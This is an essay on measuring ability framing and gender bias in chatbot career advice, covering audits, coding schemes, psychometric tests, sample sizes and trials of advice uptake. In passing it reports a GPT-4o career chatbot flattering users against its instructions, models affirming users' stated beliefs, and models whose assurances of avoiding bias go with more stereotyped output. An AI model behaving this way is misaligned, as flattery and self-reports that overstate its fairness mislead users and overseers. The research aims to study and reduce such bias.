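Megalokonomou, Silva-Goncalves and van Veldhuizen (2026), in *Gender Differences in Self-Promotion and Career Advice*, recruited 350 "workers" in the United Kingdom, half of them women. The workers took a 20-question quiz in mathematics and science and then described how well they thought they had done. Another 1,750 people, the advisers, each read the descriptions from five workers and recommended one of two follow-up quizzes to each worker. The ambitious quiz paid £2 for at least 8 correct answers out of 20, and the safer one paid £1 for at least 5. Advisers could earn half of a worker's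 bonus, so they had a reason to advise well.

Women described themselves more modestly than men did. When asked how strongly they agreed that they had performed well, women averaged 39 out of 100 and men averaged 50. Advisers recommended the ambitious option to 31% of women and 44% of men, a gap of 12 percentage points before rounding. The gap disappeared among women and men who had described themselves similarly. The advisers knew each worker's gender, but they seem to have responded to confidence rather than to gender itself.

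Modesty explains only part of the 12-point gap. Women rated themselves lower than men with the same quiz score, but the men had also scored about one point higher, so some of the gap would probably have appeared even if everyone had described themselves accurately. When advisers also saw the actual scores, the gap shrank to 9 points, and most of what remained reflected the men's better results.

Advisers believed, on average, that women would be less confident than men but perform equally well, yet they did not adjust their advice for this difference in confidence. When the researchers reminded another group of advisers about research on the difference, the gap in recommendations reversed, with 47% of women and 37% of men advised to take the ambitious option. Another 525 advisers, who had experience as managers or teachers and got no reminder, showed the same bias toward confident people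 as the original group.

In a version of the experiment that more closely resembles a chat, advisers saw only what workers had written about their performance, usually a sentence or two, and the gap was still 10 points. The researchers then had Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, rate how confident each description sounded. The gap disappeared once they accounted for these ratings, so an AI system could evidently detect the differences in tone that had influenced the human advisers.

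A chatbot could plausibly produce a similar gap. Suppose two students have the same marks in physics. One writes, "I'm really good at physics, should I study it?" The other writes, "I'm doing okay in physics, but I'm not sure I'm good enough." If the chatbot encourages the first student more, and girls more often write like the second, girls will get less ambitious advice on average, even if the chatbot has no information about their gender. Born and colleagues cite research showing that models tend to affirm the beliefs users express, which would make this unequal encouragement more likely.

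None of the audits above tested this inference, and it could be wrong. Chatbots might respond to self-doubt with extra encouragement, and the gap could then shrink or reverse. The experiment also suggests that modest wording would matter less if the student gave her marks. An ordinary counterfactual audit could not test the inference, because it gives both users the same words. Researchers would have to keep the marks the same and vary how confident the student sounds.

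If the inference is right, students' own beliefs about brilliance could also influence the advice a model gives them. Women who read that a job needs brilliance become less confident that they could do it. A girl who has learned that physics is for geniuses may ask about it more hesitantly and get a more tentative answer.

### Why the recommendations differ

A model might recommend physics to a boy and nursing to a girl because it associates brilliance with men. It might also do so because it associates empathy with women, reproduces the numbers of men and women in each job, or predicts what each student would enjoy. These causes would all produce similar recommendations, and none of the audits measured whether the models treated physics as requiring innate ability.

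The models' stated reasons might help explain their rankings. Dai and colleagues required the models to explain each of their top three and bottom three subjects in at least 50 words, and other researchers could check these explanations for references to talent and effort. But a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its ranking, and a model could recommend different subjects to a boy and a girl while giving equally encouraging reasons.

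A better test would adapt the experiment in which Bian and colleagues asked people to refer candidates for a job. Researchers could invent a degree course, describe it to a model as needing either brilliance or dedication, and ask whether it would suit a particular student. If the model recommended the course less often to girls only when the description mentioned brilliance, beliefs about ability would be the most likely cause. If the gap were the same under both descriptions, something else would have to explain it.

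## How can ability framing be detected when the advice sounds positive?

A chatbot might tell a student who is considering physics, "Your natural gift will carry you" or "Steady practice will carry you." Both sentences are encouraging, so sentiment analysis, which automatically scores how positive or negative a text sounds, is little help in telling them apart. Many sentiment programs look up each word in a list of emotional scores and combine the results. If the list rates "gift" as pleasant, the first sentence will score slightly higher, but the word would also raise the score of a sentence about birthday gifts.

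Student reviews of university instructors illustrate why a positive tone doesn't rule out ability framing. "Brilliant" and "genius" are about as positive as "excellent" and "amazing". *The Frequency of “Brilliant” and “Genius” in Teaching Evaluations* found that, across 18 fields, those where students used "brilliant" and "genius" more often tended to have a smaller share of women among new PhDs (a correlation of −0.49). The correlation for "excellent" and "amazing" was not statistically significant (0.22). The pattern for "brilliant" and "genius" also held when the researchers counted the words only in negative reviews (−0.65), where a student might complain that an instructor is a genius who can't teach.

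Text by language models can also sound positive while carrying stereotypes. *Marked Personas* (2023) examined models' descriptions of people from different groups and identified the words that distinguished each group. Many of these words reflected stereotypes, but none had a negative sentiment score. In the stories that Shihadeh and colleagues collected, InstructGPT wrote more positively about women but associated "brilliant" more with men.

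### Why equal treatment can hide the problem

Counterfactual audits miss a different problem. A model that tells every student that physics takes genius will pass, even if the message puts off more girls than boys. In an invented example, 20 out of 100 boys and 20 out of 100 girls would have chosen physics, but the remark about genius puts off one of those boys and four of those girls. Girls then make up 16 of the 35 remaining physics students, or 46%, instead of half.

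The instructor reviews are a human parallel to positive-sounding AI advice. In the average field, students used "brilliant" and "genius" more for male instructors than for female ones. The size of this gap did not predict a field's share of women (a correlation of 0.20, not significant), but the overall frequency of the words did. This suggests that how often students use the words may matter more than how unequally they apply them to men and women. The evidence is weak because the study covered only 18 fields and the researchers doubted that the male-to-female ratio of word use was a reliable measure.

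*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has fixated on treating groups identically, partly because this is convenient. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) also argues that fairness sometimes requires a model to recognize relevant differences between groups. An auditor can detect uniform framing without deciding when those differences matter, by comparing how a model describes different fields as well as how it treats different users.

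Audits are still the natural way to find advice that differs between groups, but their results depend on how they signal the user's identity to the model. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) tested automated feedback on students' essays and found that names alone produced smaller and noisier effects than openly stated identities. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), using names or an interview format to convey a group also reduced the share of stereotyped self-descriptions. An audit that finds no gap between users named "Emily" and "James" could therefore miss a gap between users who write "I'm a girl" and "I'm a boy".

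### Counting words about talent and effort

The easiest way to look for ability framing directly is to count words. Researchers collect a model's answers about several fields and list talent words, such as "genius" and "gifted", and effort words, such as "practice" and "persistence". They then calculate how often each kind of word appears per thousand words of advice.

Choosing which words to count is difficult. The researchers who analysed the instructor reviews decided against "gifted" because it appeared only about 6 times per million words, compared with 75 for "brilliant" and 27 for "genius". They rejected "talented" because a person can be talented in many ways. Their final count tracked academics' beliefs about brilliance fairly well, but it did not help predict women's share of PhDs once they held those beliefs constant (−0.06). The survey of academics remained a strong predictor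 when they held the word count constant (−0.61). Word counts therefore seem to be a noisier measure of the same belief.

Counting talent words also ignores what a sentence means. "You don't have to be a genius" and "Brilliant question!" both add to the count, while "some people just see it" does not. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack* (Dine, Shea and colleagues, 2024) measured errors of this kind in medical learners' comments about their teachers. The study's expert-made word list classified 90% of comments correctly, but it found only half of the real concerns about teaching, and 38% of the comments it flagged contained no concern. These figures imply that about 12% of comments contained a concern, so a program that never flagged anything would have been about 88% accurate.

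Researchers can also draw the words from the texts themselves. The log-odds method compares two sets of texts and ranks words by how much more common they are in one set, adjusting for rare words, whose counts are erratic. *Marked Pedagogies* used it to find the language that models used mainly for particular groups of students. If researchers compared advice about physics with advice about nursing, the method might pick out relevant words such as "intuition", but it would also pick out subject terms such as "quantum" and "patients". Someone would still have to read the list and decide which words concern ability.

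### Coding what an answer says success takes

Reading the answers avoids many of these mistakes. A coder goes through each answer, marks every condition of success (anything the answer presents as necessary or helpful for doing well), and labels it as talent, effort or training, or something else. A simple index then summarizes the answer:

*index* = (talent conditions − effort or training conditions) ÷ all conditions

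The index is the share of conditions that name talent minus the share that name effort or training. It runs from −1, when every condition names effort or training, to +1, when every condition names talent. The attribution score that Raj and colleagues used adds ability and effort, whereas this index subtracts effort from ability.

Here are two invented answers to the same student:

- **Answer A:** "Physics would be a great choice! The best students have a natural feel for how things work and spot patterns quickly. You'll need good marks in maths, and be ready to put in the hours."
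- **Answer B:** "Physics would be a great choice! The best students work through lots of problems, get help when they're stuck and learn from their mistakes. You'll need good marks in maths, and it helps to be curious."

| | Talent | Effort or training | Other | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | natural feel; spotting patterns quickly | putting in the hours | good marks | (2 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| B | none | working through problems; getting help; learning from mistakes | good marks; curiosity | (0 − 3) ÷ 5 = −0.60 |

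The index loses some information. An answer that mentions talent and effort equally often scores 0, as does one that mentions neither, so researchers should also report the two shares. The index also gives "you need a spark of genius" the same weight as "a good memory helps". Coders can record separately whether a condition is essential or useful, and whether it applies to finishing a degree or to becoming a leading physicist. They can also note whether the answer presents an ability as exceptional, inborn or both, a distinction the early questionnaires did not make.

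#### Checking that coders agree

"Spot patterns quickly" could describe either a talent or a skill that comes with practice. A coder who put the phrase under "other" would give answer A an index of 0 instead of 0.25, so at least two people should code the same answers independently, and the researchers should report how often they agree.

Human raters may not agree well on whether advice contains ability framing. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), people annotated evaluative language in texts from fields such as philosophy, medicine and business. They agreed better on whether a sentence was evaluative than on what kind of evaluation it contained. Agreement was lowest, on average, for "judgement", the category linguists use for assessments of people's character and abilities.

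When a label is rare, percentage agreement can make coders look more consistent than they are. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two models labelled tens of thousands of answers and agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer contained "erasure". But the label applied to only about 5% of answers, and two coders who each assigned it at random to 5% of answers would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.60, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Percentage agreement on ability framing would be inflated in the same way if chatbots rarely mentioned talent.

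#### Using a second model as the coder

A model can code thousands of answers cheaply, and some precautions against bias are easy. *Same question, different history* did not use any model's labels for its own answers in its analysis. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), the coding model compared pairs of texts in random order and was not told which model had written them or under what conditions. For career advice, researchers could also replace the field's name, such as "physics," with a blank before coding. Otherwise, a coding model that associates physics with genius might label the same ambiguous phrase as talent in advice about physics and as skill in advice about nursing.

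These precautions don't guarantee correct conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the most capable models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, most often by missing a real effect. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some set-ups that classified ideology or framing. Of these tasks, classifying framing is the closest to detecting ability framing in career advice. Newer models probably do better, but a model's labelling performance explained only 8% of the variation in risk, while the task explained 21%.

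The error rate was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance, where it approached 70%. Baumann and colleagues also found that trying a few models and rewordings of the instructions could produce a false positive for 94% of hypotheses with no true effect. Researchers should therefore publish their choice of model and instructions before they see the results.

Human labels are the best protection against false positives. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. But 100 labels are far too few to detect a modest difference between fields. As a reasonable compromise, people can code a random sample from every field and user group and compare their labels with the model's. The sample should include every field because if the model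 overcounts references to talent only in physics advice, the error will look like a real difference between fields.

Agreement between two models can't replace this check. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with ratings by people and by other models. For responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Models can evidently agree with each other about what counts as good behaviour while differing from people.

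### Testing whether an answer implies a questionnaire item

Researchers can also score advice using the psychologists' questionnaire. A coder, who can be a person or a second model, compares one chatbot answer with one item, such as the statement that a top physicist needs an aptitude that can't be taught. The coder decides whether the answer implies the item, contradicts it or does neither. Repeating this for all four items and reverse-scoring the effort items gives each answer a score that researchers can compare with surveys of people.

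A similar method already exists for measuring values. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) uses one language model to break a text into statements and another to score each statement for the values it expresses, then combines the scores. The steps would be much the same for beliefs about fields, though the method was not designed to measure them.

The items often fit the advice poorly because they are about top scholars. "You'll find the first year easy with a mind like yours" suggests a belief about talent but implies nothing about top scholars, so most answers might fall under "neither". Researchers could reword the items to be about degrees, but they would need a new survey of people for comparison.

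Software that measures how similar an answer is to a questionnaire item may not show whether one implies the other. "Physics takes a gift" and "physics doesn't take a gift" share nearly all their words and could score as very similar. There is also no natural point at which two texts become similar enough to count as a match. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) describes work that compared questionnaire items with the names of the traits they measure, across 459 psychological scales, and notes that the cut-off remained largely arbitrary.

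### Giving the questionnaire to the model

A much simpler method is to ask the model itself how far it agrees with each item on the questionnaire, which gives a score for each field. But in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) think studies that only administer a scale and report the scores have limited scientific value. Researchers also have to show that the test gives consistent results (reliability) and measures what it is supposed to measure (validity). Concepts such as personality might also mean something different for a model than for a person.

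In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard tests of sexism, racism and morality. Small changes in wording usually had little effect on the answers, but reversing the order of the answer options often changed them. On the sexism test, one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept the same answer only 19% of the time. A model like that might be responding to an option's position as much as to its meaning.

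The tests also failed to predict behaviour. Jung and colleagues compared models' sexism scores with the language in the reference letters the models wrote for men and women, and found that models with lower scores tended to write more sexist letters. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the test but filled women's letters with praise for qualities like a "warm and generous spirit", which is another case of bias in text that sounds entirely positive.

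One possible reason is that the purpose of the items is obvious. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked the values of eight open models by their questionnaire answers and, separately, by the probabilities the models assigned to ready-made replies to everyday requests. The rankings from two values questionnaires correlated well with each other (0.74 on average) but only weakly with the rankings from the replies (0.31 and 0.28). People's questionnaire answers, by contrast, did help predict which replies they identified with. When the researchers rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, the models answered less consistently.

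Perhaps the problem is that researchers have been giving models tests of human traits. Contreras checked this by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests, and giving them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers were consistent but barely matched how 151 people rated the models' behaviour (an average correlation of 0.09). The main exception was how wordy the models were.

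*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results, from tests of 11 models. Broad personality questions did not predict the models' behaviour, but questions about a specific behaviour did when the task testing it followed in the same conversation. The correlation averaged 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (going along with what others think), which is similar to figures for people. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation collapsed for sycophancy.

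For implicit bias, the link remained but ran in the wrong direction. Within a conversation, the more strongly a model stated that it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its responses tended to be (−0.59). A model's assurance that it will avoid bias could therefore be a sign of more stereotyped responses.

None of these studies used the questionnaire about brilliance and fields, which concerns subjects such as physics or nursing rather than the model's own character. This difference is helpful because a model might play down talent for every field, since "anyone can become a top scholar" is the nicer answer, and still rank the fields in the same order as its advice does. Researchers could check by giving a model the questionnaire about 30 fields, collecting ordinary career advice about the same fields in separate conversations, and comparing the two rankings. Until then, a low questionnaire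 score is not good evidence that a chatbot's advice avoids talk about genius.

### Mapping word associations

Researchers can use word associations to study beliefs without asking about them directly. In *Cognitive network science reveals bias in GPT-3, ChatGPT, and GPT-4*, Abramski, Citraro and colleagues (2023) used this method to study negative attitudes to mathematics. For each of ten cue words, including "math", "physics", "art" and "teacher", they asked each model for three words that came to mind, each with a rating from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They collected at least 159 responses to each cue, to match an earlier study of 159 high school students, and linked each cue to its responses to form a network.

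The models' associations with mathematics and science were negative overall, especially for mathematics. GPT-4's associations were less negative than those of the older models or the students. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method would still work. Researchers could study ability framing by using the names of fields as cues and counting how often the responses concern talent or effort. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) shows how to match cues between people and models, and one of its word lists, drawn from research on stereotypes, includes terms for ability.

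The positive and negative ratings would be no better than sentiment analysis at detecting ability framing, since a model could rate both "genius" and "practice" as 5. A model's associations may also differ from its advice. For example, it might link physics with "genius" because of Einstein, yet tell students that physicists learn by practising. And 159 responses from one model may vary much less than responses from 159 students, because they are repeated samples from a single system.

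### Showing the advice to readers

All of these methods measure the text or the model. To find out what the advice conveys, researchers have to show it to people.

In *Mistakes Help Us Grow*, Handa, Clapper and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,006 students aged 13 to 15 and 174 teachers to read short classroom exchanges. Some exchanges included a mathematics teacher's original, unsupportive remark, while others included a version that trained teachers or GPT-4 had rewritten to encourage a growth mindset.

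The researchers asked whether the teacher seemed to believe that students can't really change how good they are at mathematics. They did not ask how much growth mindset a remark conveyed, because they expected that question to confuse people. Students also rated how embarrassed they would feel about a mistake and whether the teacher would respect them, then chose between an easy and a hard assignment for extra credit. About 20% chose the hard assignment after reading original remarks, compared with 37% after reading remarks that GPT-4 had rewritten and then improved once. Both figures are adjusted for the students' backgrounds.

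Handa and colleagues also note that many teachers think they are encouraging a growth mindset when they are only being positive, for example by adding "I believe in you". Human coders might likewise mistake positivity for growth-mindset encouragement in a chatbot's answers, which is a good reason to ask them specific questions.

Researchers could test career advice by randomly showing students one of two versions of an answer, such as answers A and B above. Both versions should recommend the same subject and be equally long, as the job adverts were in the experiments by Lourenco and colleagues. Students would first rate their interest in the subject and how much they feel they would belong in it. They would then say whether the adviser seems to think that physics takes a gift, and whether they think so themselves. The questions about talent should come last because they could draw students'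 attention to wording they would otherwise have skimmed.

Real chatbot answers differ in many ways, so researchers would probably have to edit them to get a cleaner comparison, which would make the advice less realistic. Testing wording on readers is also slower and more expensive than counting words, so it makes sense to use the cheaper methods first to find which kinds of wording are common, and then test those.

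### Separating the field from the user

Whichever measure researchers choose, they need to compare answers across fields and users in the same study. The table shows the share of an invented model's answers that describe talent as necessary for success.

| | Boy asks | Girl asks |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 50% | 30% |
| Psychology | 10% | 10% |

Three calculations describe the pattern:

- **Effect of the field:** the average is 40% for physics and 10% for psychology, a difference of 30 percentage points.
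- **Effect of the user's gender:** the average is 30% for boys and 20% for girls, a difference of 10 points.
- **Interaction:** the gap between boys and girls is 20 points in physics and 0 in psychology, so the gap depends on the field by 20 points.

This model mentions talent more often in answers about physics, and more often still when a boy asks. A second model might mention talent in 40% of physics answers and 10% of psychology answers, regardless of who asks. It would have the same 30-point field effect but no gender effect or interaction, so a counterfactual audit would flag the first model but not the second.

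Comparing only physics and psychology can't show that beliefs about brilliance are responsible, because the two fields also differ in how much mathematics they involve. With 30 fields, researchers could check whether the share of answers that mention talent rises with the brilliance scores from surveys of people. They could also add requests that don't state a gender.

The three effects describe only the advice. Readers can add an interaction of their own, which only an experiment on people can measure.

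### How many answers are enough?

Since chatbots' answers vary, a handful of them proves little. Suppose a model names talent in 30% of its answers about psychology and 35% of its answers about physics. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there isn't one (5% significance). The number of answers they need for each field is approximately

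*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65] ÷ (0.35 − 0.30)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for 5% significance and 80% power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two percentages, and the last term is the squared difference between them. The result is about 1,370 answers per field, or 2,740 in total. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about a quarter as many.

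The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but researchers often send the same prompt many times. Answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so ten of them contain less information than answers to ten different prompts. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of answers per prompt and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and researchers need about 2,600 answers per field. If they turn off the model's randomness, repeated answers will be nearly identical and add almost no information.

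Sending each prompt in two versions, one about physics and one about psychology, can recover some of this loss. An oddly worded prompt then affects both fields, so much of its influence cancels out when the fields are compared.

Coding errors make differences between fields harder to detect. If a word list finds only half of the answers that name talent and flags no others, true rates of 30% and 35% will be measured as 15% and 17.5%. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 3,400 answers per field.

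Detecting an interaction takes even more data. If one of the four combinations in a table like the one above is at 35% and the others are at 30%, researchers would need about 2,700 answers for each combination, or nearly 10,800 in total, to detect the difference. Collecting that many answers is affordable with a chatbot but would be very expensive with human readers, and the interaction may arise in the readers rather than in the chatbot.

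### Long conversations, omissions and tone

Most audits look at a single answer, but students can ask follow-up questions. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an OpenAI audit that compared users with different names, used only the first message of each conversation, partly because a chatbot's earlier replies can influence what a user writes next. Using only first messages keeps the comparison fair, but it misses a chatbot that starts with general encouragement and brings up natural ability only when the student says she is struggling.

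One solution is a fixed script, in which every simulated student sends the same five messages whatever the chatbot replies. This makes the conversations easy to compare, although some messages will fit badly with the replies. Alternatively, a second model can play the student and respond naturally, but any difference in the advice might then come from how that model plays a girl or a boy. Either way, researchers should count each conversation as one observation, because the answers within it depend on one another.

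The student's own words may also matter. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a policy after only being asked to evaluate it. Similarly, a student who asks "Do I have to be a genius?" might lead the chatbot to talk more about talent later, even if it first answers no. A good test would include some students who raise the subject and some who don't.

Omissions are harder to detect because there is nothing to count. A chatbot might explain that nurses learn through training and supervised practice, but describe only the exciting discoveries in physics. The physics answers would contain no conditions of success, so the index would be undefined, and a student might fill the gap with what she has heard elsewhere about physicists. Coders can catch omissions with a checklist of things an answer could have mentioned, such as how people learn the necessary skills and where to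 get help. They can then compare how often each item is missing across fields.

Advice can convey an expectation through its tone without mentioning ability. "You'd do well in physics" and "Physics is tough, but I'm sure you'd manage!" are both encouraging, but the second might leave a student wondering why the adviser needed to reassure her. Research on teachers has found that even lavish praise can lead classmates to think a pupil is less clever. Researchers could show chatbot answers like these to teenagers, without revealing whom the chatbot was advising, and ask how well the adviser expects the student to do. A second model could estimate this more cheaply, but only after its ratings had matched the teenagers' on a large sample of answers.

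## Does AI advice change choices, and how much could it matter at scale?

The wording of AI advice affects who enters a field only if it changes what people do. A student can read that physics takes a natural gift, notice what the chatbot is implying, and still apply to study physics. Researchers have studied whether people say they follow a chatbot's advice, what they write with its help, which degrees they apply for and, less often, whether they enrol. None of the studies below varied what the chatbot said about talent, so they can show how much influence AI advice has in general, but not how much a remark about natural gifts has.

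### Do people follow what a chatbot suggests?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). It randomly assigned most of them to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and a control group to talk to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

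But 59.5% of the control group also reported following the chatbot's advice. Many people evidently report following whatever a chatbot suggests, perhaps because the suggestions are easy or match what they already planned to do. In a separate analysis by topic, people were less likely to follow advice about careers (64.8%) than about health (73.0%). All the topic figures are lower than the overall 75.6%, so the two analyses must have counted people differently, and the careers figure can't be compared directly with the control group's.

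The stakes of the advice made little difference to whether people followed it. People said they had followed more than 60% of the advice that an automated grader rated as consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow advice. So were people whose chatbot had access to their personal details (77.7%, compared with 73.6% without access).

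These figures are self-reported, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. "Following advice" about a career could also mean just updating a CV. And a student might follow a chatbot's suggestion to visit a physics department but forget its remark about natural gifts, or the reverse.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly. But readers may not ask whether a chatbot has justified a passing assumption like "physics rewards a natural gift."

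Talking to a chatbot can also change how people feel about their plans, even if it recommends nothing. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analyse a trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked to a GPT-4o chatbot, and others answered nearly identical questions on a static form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, chatbot users ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and more doubtful about them. They were also more flexible, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers. All the effects were small, with standardized coefficients between 0.04 and 0.13 in size.

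When Nepal and colleagues read the conversations, they found that the chatbot praised users in half of its turns, despite instructions not to flatter them. The praise was unrelated to any outcome, but the users the chatbot pressed most often to make a decision reported the most doubt afterwards. The pressure may have caused the doubt, or the chatbot may have pressed these users more often because they were already hesitant.

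### Writing career plans with a biased assistant

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's gender bias carries over into what students write. Each student wrote a career plan for a fictional undergraduate. The undergraduates' biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns.

In the first part of the study, Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the plans, 800 with a neutral prompt and 800 with a biased one. The neutral prompt told it to consider only the person's experience and skills. The biased prompt told it to suggest stereotypically male jobs to men and stereotypically female jobs to women. In the second part, 123 university students each wrote one plan in a laboratory, either with no AI, with the neutral assistant or with the biased one.

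The researchers used a classifier to label each sentence in the plans as "agentic" (about goals, independence or achievement) or "communal" (about warmth and cooperation). The agency gap is the share of agentic sentences in plans for men minus the share in plans for women. They also counted how many plans recommended a stereotypical job, meaning one in which over 60% of American workers share the person's gender.

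| Who wrote the plans | Agency gap | Stereotypical job |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, neutral prompt | 0.02 | 35% |
| Model alone, biased prompt | 0.34 | 74% |
| Students, no AI | 0.12 | 45% |
| Students, neutral assistant | 0.03 | 39% |
| Students, biased assistant | 0.24 | 71% |

The first two rows show only that the biased prompt worked, while the last three contain the evidence about people. Students with the biased assistant recommended a stereotypical job in 30 of 42 plans, compared with 18 of 40 for students without AI, a statistically significant difference. Their plans for women also contained fewer agentic sentences (48%, against 63% without AI), while their plans for men hardly changed. None of these students reported noticing unusual suggestions.

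The result for the agency gap is less certain than it looks. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the gap was about 0.12 larger with the biased assistant than with no AI, which is within the margin of error of about 0.15. Students who had no AI also wrote more agentic plans for men than for women, so the stereotype did not start with the model.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that a neutral assistant might even reduce stereotyping, but the difference between 39% and 45% could easily be due to chance. Students with the neutral assistant recommended male-dominated jobs in about 60% of plans for both women and men. That keeps the rate of stereotypical jobs low for women, but it shows that an assistant can lean towards certain jobs while treating women and men the same.

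The study's main limitation as evidence about career advice is that the researchers told the assistant to be biased. An ordinary chatbot would probably have a weaker influence. The students were also planning someone else's career, and they may have borrowed the assistant's wording without believing it. Teachers and counsellors who use a chatbot to draft advice are in a similar position. They could pass on its bias to students who trust them, even if those students never use the chatbot.

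### From an application to a degree

The best evidence about real choices comes from Chile, where researchers have tried to persuade more students to become teachers. They can track the results because students apply to most universities through one national system, ranking up to ten combinations of university and degree.

An early attempt used emails that stressed different reasons to teach. *Humans versus Chatbots* (Ajzenman, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) reports that emails about the prestige and enjoyment of teaching reduced the number of high-achieving students who applied to education degrees, while emails about pay and conditions increased applications from lower-achieving students. The emails were not about brilliance, but the results show that how a message describes a field can change who applies, even when every version is positive.

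For the 2021–22 admissions round, the researchers replaced the emails with WhatsApp conversations. Trained tutors, mostly student teachers, contacted 8,161 students, and a chatbot with prewritten replies contacted twice as many. The tutors raised the share of students who ranked an education degree first by 1.25 percentage points, from about 13%, and raised enrolment by 0.9 points, although the enrolment result was statistically significant only by a looser standard than usual. The chatbot's effects were smaller and not statistically significant.

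Kai, a newer chatbot, can write its own replies using a small OpenAI model. *Can AI Replace Human Counselors at Scale?* (Ajzenman, Del Toro Mijares and colleagues, 2026) compared it with trained human counsellors and with no contact, in an experiment with about 41,000 students. Among students already interested in teaching, Kai significantly increased the share who ranked an education degree first. The human counsellors' effect was smaller and not significant.

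This doesn't show that Kai was more persuasive than a person. The plan in Ajzenman's *Humans versus Smartbots* (2024) assigned 20,000 students to Kai and only 9,000 to the counsellors, so the trial was better at detecting an effect of Kai than one of the counsellors. With the planned numbers, it could reliably detect a human effect of about 1.25 points, the same as the tutors had achieved in the earlier trial, but it could easily have missed a slightly smaller one.

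Kai shows that a conversation with a chatbot can change real applications. But Kai was built to promote one profession, and the charity behind it contacted students who had agreed to hear from it. A passing phrase about genius from a general-purpose chatbot would have to influence choices without that promotional design or an audience that had agreed to be contacted.

Students also used Kai and human counsellors differently. *From human counselors to AI agents* by Ajzenman, del Toro Mijares and colleagues (2025), an earlier account of the trial, reports that 63% of the questions to Kai were factual, such as what teachers earn, compared with 26% of the questions to counsellors. Students more often asked people questions like "Am I patient enough to teach?" If they use other chatbots in the same way, they may seldom ask questions that invite an answer about natural ability. But an adviser at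 an American charity told Work Shift, a news site about education and employment, that students type things to a chatbot that they won't say to adults even when asked.

#### Why applications are not enrolments

A change in applications can disappear before students enrol. In *Shaping Major Choice*, Johnston, Meer and Serra (2026) studied an intervention in Texas that worked through high school counsellors. It substantially increased interest in economics among university applicants, especially high-achieving women, but did not significantly change what students went on to major in. The experiments on job adverts measured only stated interest, so their effects could fade in the same way.

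The effects of more intensive help seem to last longer. *Brief Yet Effective* describes a Chilean trial with 26,853 students in which an information package and four one-hour group sessions with counsellors improved enrolment and persistence in higher education. *Closing Gaps*, also from Chile, notes that letters, emails and websites typically change students' paths little, while mentoring and help in person can be very effective. A chatbot is hard to place between these two groups because it can be as personal as a mentor, but students in the Kai trial sent it fewer than four messages each on average.

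Enrolment is also hard to interpret because degrees have limited places. A student whom Kai persuades to apply may take a place from someone in the control group, so the Chilean researchers treat enrolment as a secondary outcome. Similarly, if talk of brilliance deters a woman from applying to a popular physics course, another student may take her place, leaving the course just as full but possibly with fewer women.

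Evidence about jobs is even more limited. The registration for *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* describes a trial with about 4,000 jobseekers that compares guidance from AI, people, and both together. The trial is designed to distinguish advice that informs people from advice that merely persuades them. Persuasion should lead to more effort at first, but also to more regret and less persistence.

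### One model and many counsellors

One human counsellor might tell every girl that physics is for geniuses, while another might tell them all that anyone can learn it. Across a country, such differences partly cancel out, but a widely used model gives all its users advice with the same leaning.

An invented example shows the size of this difference. Suppose 1,000 counsellors each advise 500 women, and each counsellor's way of talking about physics randomly raises or lowers the share of those women who enter it, typically by about one percentage point. If the counsellors' effects are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical change across all 500,000 women is 1 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.03 points, which is about 160 women. If one model with an effect of the same typical size advised all the women instead, the typical change would be about one point, or 5,000 women.

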